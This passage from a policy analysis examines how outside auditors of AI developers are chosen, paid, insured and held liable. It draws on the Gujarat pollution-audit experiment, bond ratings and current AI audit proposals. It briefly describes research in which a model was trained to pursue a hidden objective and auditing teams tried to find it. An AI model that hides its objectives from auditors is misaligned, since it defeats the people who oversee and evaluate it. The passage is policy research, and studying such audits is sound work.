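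Ball anticipated this objection. Under his proposal, a government commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore avoid a lenient certifier, because a disaster at another client could end their own protection. This safeguard depends on the commission being willing to revoke a license. If most of the industry used the same certifier, revocation would expose all those companies together, and the commission would be under great pressure to find a milder penalty. Regulators became similarly cautious about the remaining large accounting firms after Andersen collapsed.

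Fathom has kept the legal reward but made it more flexible. In October 2025 its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that the next version of SB 813 would change the type of protection. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* treats protection from lawsuits as one incentive a state could choose, and *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promises participating companies "legal clarity." Citizen Portal reported from a committee hearing that a draft of Ohio's bill includes a presumption in favor of verified developers.

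Fathom had its own interest in the first bill. It told the Senate committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers. Although it takes no corporate donations, which makes it less dependent on developers, a liability shield that drew them into certification could have brought it work. Its argument that voluntary schemes need an incentive is still sound. Without a shield, developers need another reason to seek an audit, such as winning customers, or the law has to require one.

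### Immunity for the auditor

A federal bill would require audits but protect the auditor from most liability for catastrophes. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make the largest frontier developers hire a federally licensed IVO to assess whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. If such a catastrophe happened, people could sue the IVO only over deaths and serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct, not over property damage alone. They would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the government's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

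The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office leaves out this immunity. Fathom welcomed the bill and said it would hold both developers and verifiers accountable, since the government could revoke the license of an IVO whose work failed. That penalty may be too small. An IVO with five clients, each worth $4 million in future profit, would lose $20 million. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $1 million, half the cost of honesty in the example.

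Other parts of the bill would make discovery more likely. IVOs would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could demand the unredacted evidence or order another assessment. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime. But the fines in the section on IVOs apply only to developers, and an assessor who was merely careless would owe the victims nothing.

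The practical case for immunity is that a small evaluator could not pay the damages from a catastrophe, and might refuse the work if a mistake could bankrupt it. A cap on damages, like the one in section 11 for accountants, would meet much of this concern while keeping some deterrent. The House had referred the bill to committee by July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### Where the threat of damages stops working

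An auditor can't lose more than it owns. If the firm in the example had only $10 million available for damages, concealment would cost it $1.5 million on average, whether the victims had lost $30 million or $3 billion. The problem is worst for specialists. If exposure cost an evaluator only its other clients, as in the earlier example, one with five clients would lose $16 million, and damages would have to exceed $24 million for honesty to be more profitable. One with two clients would lose $4 million, and damages would have to exceed $36 million. The accounting firm with 200 clients could afford damages but wouldn't need the threat of them, because it already had so much other business to lose. Liability is therefore most needed for the auditors that are least able to pay.

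Victims also have to connect their loss to the audit. Suppose an evaluator understates a model's hacking ability and someone later uses the model to attack a hospital. The hospital must show that a careful evaluator would have found the problem, that the developer would then have delayed or changed the model, and that the attacker could not have done the same with a different model. The developer is easier to sue. California's *AB 316*, as summarized by CalMatters, limits the defenses of anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, but those words don't clearly cover someone who audited it.

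This uncertainty reduces the deterrent. If exposed concealment led to a successful $30 million claim only a quarter of the time, concealment would cost about $1.4 million on average. Victims would have to win more than two-thirds of the time for honesty to be more profitable.

Auditors can also protect themselves by saying less. Within a few years of *Ultramares*, American auditors had stopped "certifying" accounts and started giving an opinion on them. Steven Kaplan and David Williams (2013) found that warning that a client might not survive made a lawsuit against the auditor less likely. An AI evaluator could likewise write that its tests "did not identify evidence" of a dangerous ability and add three pages of limitations. Some of those limitations would be useful to readers. But if the evaluator never states how dangerous it thinks the model is, a regulator has little to act on and victims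 have little basis for a lawsuit.

Liability could also lead auditors to stop offering the service. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits. Unlimited liability could drive out nonprofit evaluators and leave the work to large accounting firms. A capped liability that applies only to audits the law requires, and leaves volunteers and academic researchers under the ordinary rules, would be less harmful.

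Negligence claims do have one advantage over punishments for fraud. Bazerman and his colleagues argued that most biased auditors believe their own conclusions. A fraud case against them will usually fail, but a negligence case can succeed if a careful auditor would have checked further. For this to work in AI, courts would need an agreed standard for what a careful auditor does, which the field still lacks.

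### What insurance can add

Compulsory insurance would help with the shortage of money. The EU AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless their government takes on the liability. Insurers could also charge careless auditors more, ask to see their methods, or refuse to cover them, which would add a check that the client doesn't control.

But insurance can weaken the auditor's own incentive. If a policy paid all but the first $1 million of a $30 million claim, concealment would cost the auditor in the example only $1.05 million on average, plus any later rise in its premiums. The insurer would have to monitor the auditor's work closely to restore the lost incentive. Professional policies also usually exclude deliberate dishonesty, so a victim might receive nothing if the auditor knew about the fault and hid it. A compulsory scheme could require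 the insurer to pay the victim anyway, then recover the money from the auditor.

Many insurers are moving to exclude AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a clause for professional and directors' liability policies that excluded almost any claim arising from the use or development of AI. An AI auditor whose policy contained such a clause might have no cover for its main business. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026.

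Specialist insurers do the opposite and make testing a condition of cover. Armilla, which began selling AI liability policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025, assesses a company's model before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched the same year, links insurance for AI agents to regular testing and a standard called AIUC-1. These insurers lose money if a bad model passes, so they have more reason than the developer to want an accurate result. But they also want to sell policies. Their experience so far is mostly with chatbots and business software, where failures are frequent enough to price.

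Nobody has comparable data on a model that helps kill thousands of people. Data on nuclear accidents are similarly scarce. A 1957 law made American power-plant operators carry private insurance, limited their total liability and had the government cover larger losses. Amendments in 1975 shifted much of the government's share to the operators, who must all contribute if an accident costs more than the private insurance covers. A similar system for AI would put most of the cost of a catastrophe on developers, who have far more money than their auditors and more control over the danger.

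## What happens when someone else appoints and pays the auditor

Damages, inspections and certificates can discourage an auditor from hiding a fault, but the audited firm still chooses its auditor, as it does under current American policy. In September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which each company would work with an "independent external auditor", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). In December the White House said that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would each hire an auditor by the end of the month. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

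Few markets use separately appointed auditors, so evidence on them is scarce. The best of it comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different arrangement.

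The old system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The board could withdraw certification from anyone who filed false reports, but it seldom looked closely at the reports because it didn't believe them. Some auditors were evidently skipping measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

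The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
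- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks, and repeated a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to pass and perhaps less suspicious than a very low figure. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

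The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditors still understated pollution. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

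The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the board punished violations. A plant at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or lost its power supply over 70% of the time, while one just over the limit seldom did. Honest reports changed behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them. New York City's hiring rule sets no minimum ratio between groups, so a more honest bias audit there might not change the software.

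### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from having someone else appoint the auditor. Each plant got either all of the changes or none of them, because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firms reported more pollution when the central fund had assigned and paid them. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result. The extra income alone can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent it on careful work for all its clients.

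The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors at these plants were already reporting higher figures in the first year, before the bonus existed, so assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together had some effect without it. The repeat measurements probably had an effect of their own, because audit firms that had recently had a client checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system.

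Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the Gujarat system depended on one another. If nobody repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could take a bribe, or pocket the fee and invent the figures. Without assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win clients. Even an assigned auditor would have reason to skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover their cost. An AI scheme that assigned auditors but never checked their work would lack part of the system that succeeded in Gujarat.

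The inequality from earlier shows why assignment should help. Honesty cost the auditor in that example $2 million on average, because the client might leave. If the client can't dismiss the auditor or influence its next assignment, q (the chance of losing the client) is zero and honesty costs nothing. Concealment still puts $20 million of other work at risk, so even a 1% chance of discovery makes it cost $200,000 on average. Assignment also works for an evaluator with only two clients, whereas without it, inspections would have to raise the chance of discovery above 25%.

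The result depends on the appointing body refusing further work to auditors it catches concealing faults. If it kept them in the draw and nobody could sue, an auditor would lose nothing by concealing a fault. A company could also buy an auditor's silence by promising later consulting work. A promise of $300,000 would more than cover the auditor's risk if the chance of discovery were 1%, but the company would have to offer over $1 million if it were 5%.

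Some AI evaluations are harder to check than a chimney's emissions. A second auditor can recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates and should get the same answer. But if two teams disagree about whether a model can help make a pathogen, one may simply be better at drawing out the model's abilities. If auditors earn a bonus for matching the checker's answer, a team could lose it for being more skillful than the checker.

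A planted fault would be a fairer test of auditors, because the appointing body would know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded with access to the model's internals and training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. However, a planted fault might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

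Gujarat's results also cover only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for an AI audit meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

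### Who pays for factory audits and bond ratings

Other industries offer evidence on how payment alone affects auditors. Clothing brands and other multinationals hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct on working conditions. The brand pays for some audits and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines nearly 17,000 of these audits, which one large firm conducted at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries.

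Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before, when the team had less auditing experience or training, and when every member was a man. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors may become friendly with the managers, and that they keep looking at the problems they noticed last time, while a new team is more likely to notice other problems.

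The finding on training slightly supports the case for credentials, since it suggests that competence affects what an auditor finds. But a well-trained auditor may find more violations and still feel pressure from whoever is paying to leave some out.

Unlike the Gujarat study, this one had no repeat measurements, so it counts the violations auditors reported but can't show how many there were. Nobody assigned the payers or audit teams at random. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run than others, and a returning auditor may find fewer violations because the factory fixed the ones from the previous visit. Researchers can adjust only for differences they can observe. The results therefore fit the Gujarat result but don't prove that payment caused the difference in reported violations.

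Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings, while its rival Moody's had already begun to charge the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Standard & Poor's had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did, but that its ratings rose and the difference disappeared once it also began charging issuers. The increases were concentrated in bonds where the agency had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees. Other changes in the bond market could have contributed, but Moody's is a useful comparison because it charged issuers throughout.

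It could therefore be better for customers, rather than developers, to pay for some AI audits. A group of hospitals considering a diagnostic tool, for example, has good reason to want an accurate report. Having customers pay works less well when the danger is to outsiders, because a company buying an AI model to write software gains little by paying to find out whether the model could help a terrorist.

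### Proposals for AI auditors

Lawmakers and researchers have suggested many ways to organize outside testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) mentions a single testing organization, a government body that approves models before release, and assessors embedded inside AI companies. It warns that a badly designed system could protect the companies more than the public. The main proposals differ in who would select the auditor, who would pay, and what the auditor could examine and publish.

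A clearinghouse comes closest to the Gujarat design. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026) calls on Congress to create a federal body that would accredit AI auditing firms and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The clearinghouse would oversee the firms directly and set minimum standards for accreditation.

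If a clearinghouse assigned and paid auditors, a developer would no longer choose its auditor or pay it directly. But if joining is voluntary, the developer may also be able to leave. It couldn't punish an individual auditor for an honest report, but it could threaten to leave and stop paying fees, which would give the clearinghouse a reason to avoid strict auditors. Compulsory fees would remove that threat. Congress would still have to give auditors access to models, freedom over scope and a right to publish, because neutral assignment doesn't provide them.

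*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that developers set up a pooled fund, with each leading company contributing 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On 2025 figures, each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the assessors.

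Koivula and Tlaie take their model from the German inspection associations known as TÜV. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. But when TÜV Rheinland certified the French maker of the faulty breast implants, that company was paying it directly. An inspection body may not keep a reputation built on collective inspection when its clients start paying it directly.

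Besides pooling payment, the plan would rotate assessors after a set period, approve a list of evaluation methods, give assessors enough access through secure environments, and let them report interference through a protected channel. It would also punish companies that retaliated. But a voluntary fund would have few contributors. If five companies paid equal shares, each would provide 20% of the budget, more than the 10% or 15% that audit firms in other industries often accept from one client. The fund would be safer if the law set the contributions, as it does for the board that inspects American auditors.

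A regulator could also appoint auditors itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a bank, choose the reviewer and make the bank pay. Paying gives the bank little leverage, because it can't withhold the fee or choose a different reviewer next time. The regulator also sets the scope and receives the report. A similar power over AI developers would suit investigations after an incident, when a company has the strongest reason to keep some subjects out of scope. With that power, a regulator would have decided whether to allow OpenAI's exclusions from the METR and Redwood inquiry.

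### Governments as evaluators

Governments sometimes do audits themselves instead of leaving them to private auditors. Stein and colleagues examine nine cases, including the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, the approval of medical software and the audit of company accounts. They divide an audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies assess only the auditors.

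Frontier AI has features that were associated with more public auditing in the nine regimes, such as severe potential harm and a few dominant firms. Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to take part directly in tests that need access to a model's internals. Private evaluators could run tests that only require prompting the model, under public supervision. For other work, auditors could be appointed from a private pool according to their expertise. A large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public staff, by a rough estimate.

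That number matters because an agency without enough experts can make little use of its formal authority. Aviation ranks among the most public of the nine regimes, yet the FAA relied on Boeing employees to approve much of the 737 MAX.

The UK AI Security Institute, an established government evaluator, designs its own tests and is funded by taxpayers, so an AI company can't threaten its income. But it began without legal power to demand access to a model. Leading developers promised in November 2023 to cooperate with government testing before release, and Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given the institute pre-release access. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave it access before the end of 2024. A developer that gives access voluntarily can also limit it, so the institute still has to worry about q even though it has no fee to lose.

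The European Union has stronger powers. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). The panel can alert the European Commission to serious risks from general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can then demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel mainly advises, so the Commission still needs people and equipment to do the testing.

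| | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Needs separate rules | Needs separate rules | Needs separate rules |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, by formula | By agreement with developers | Methods the fund approves | Left to later standards |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator | The regulator | The audited firm or a levy | Compulsory if the law says so | The regulator | The regulator, within the law |
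| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | Developer's consent | The institute, within its access | The institute, within any confidentiality terms |
| Evaluation under the EU AI Act | The Commission | Public funds | Compulsory | The Commission | The Commission, without trade secrets |

Testing by a public body can also keep the questions secret from the company being tested, which Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI did not do. In July 2026 NIST, the US government's standards agency, announced a program that tests AI models on data their developers have not seen. However, the program starts with image analysis, and participation is voluntary.

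Even an evaluator with public funding may have to buy its tools from the company it is testing. Stan reports that METR and Redwood's inquiry into OpenAI's agents used about $400,000 in free OpenAI credits, and the investigators relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. A government could pay for the credits instead of OpenAI donating them, but the investigators would still depend on OpenAI's model. To use another company's model, they would need OpenAI's permission to take the records off its premises.

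### Shortages, secrets and political pressure

Random assignment needs more than a handful of auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them volunteered than the researchers could use, probably because the new system paid well. Few organizations can test a frontier model, and some of those will have conflicts of interest. If only three could do a particular audit and two had recently worked for the developer, there would be only one left to assign.

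An appointing body could protect evaluators' independence without choosing them at random. It could pick the best-qualified evaluator and stop the developer from dismissing it. Even if only one evaluator were qualified, a fixed appointment would keep it from losing the work because of an honest report. Higher fees might also attract more evaluators over time.

Having someone else appoint auditors doesn't quickly increase their number, though. Nearly all English councils let Public Sector Audit Appointments, a company owned by their own sector, choose their auditors and set the fees. By the deadline in September 2023, auditors had signed off the previous year's accounts for only five of 467 local bodies, partly because there were too few auditors and audits had become more demanding. A compulsory AI audit scheme with the same problem would have to delay releases or let developers release models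 before their audits were finished.

Developers can reasonably object that rotating auditors would spread their secrets among more people. An evaluator might see unreleased models, security weaknesses and plans worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Secure rooms on the developer's premises and strict limits on who could work for a rival afterward would help. So would less frequent rotation, which would also mean fewer new teams having to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The factory study is a reason not to make appointments too long, but an appointing body could keep the same firm and replace some of its people.

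Public bodies have their own reasons to want a favorable result. A government may hope that its AI companies will win export markets or supply its armed forces. Rugaber and colleagues reported that at the signing of the September accord, Trump praised the executives for technology that he said would produce "unbelievable growth". An evaluator that depends on such a government for its next appointment still has to consider that an unfavorable result could lose it a client, which is now the government.

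The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the work under public oversight because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. However, the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and whoever controlled it could choose lenient firms or withhold assignments from strict ones. Random assignment among qualified firms would make such favoritism harder, which is its main advantage over choosing the best firm each time.

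Industry can also capture public examiners. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. She said that in 2012 her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy, then fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her account was true. If it is true, being paid by the New York Fed rather than Goldman did not protect her from colleagues who wanted a smooth relationship with the bank.

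An industry body with legal powers would be even more exposed to capture. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organization whose rules would bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and the courts would hear appeals. Lawfare proposes to guard against capture by carefully designing the organization's governance. Careful design is necessary, but the accounting profession's Public Oversight Board had a majority of outside members and still lost a dispute with the profession, which funded it. Control over the budget would matter as much as the number of outside members.

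Publication is another check on public evaluators, because outsiders can't detect favoritism in a secret process. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized a White House framework for evaluating frontier models for this reason, objecting that the government would not reveal the criteria, the companies covered, the "trusted partners" or the reasoning behind its decisions. Some details of a dangerous capability should stay secret, but the evaluators' names, the rules for appointing them and a summary of their conclusions usually don't need to.

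Access is the hardest problem for voluntary schemes. About three in ten of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year, although they could be closed for it, and the new system barely changed that share. The dirtiest plants may have been especially likely to stay out. A developer with something to hide could decline to join a clearinghouse, stop contributing to a fund or refuse a government evaluator. Even if the developer were legally required to admit the evaluator, it could withhold a transcript or supply a weaker version of the model. The evaluator would need the power to inspect records on site and question staff, and the penalty for obstruction would have to be worse for the developer than a bad report.
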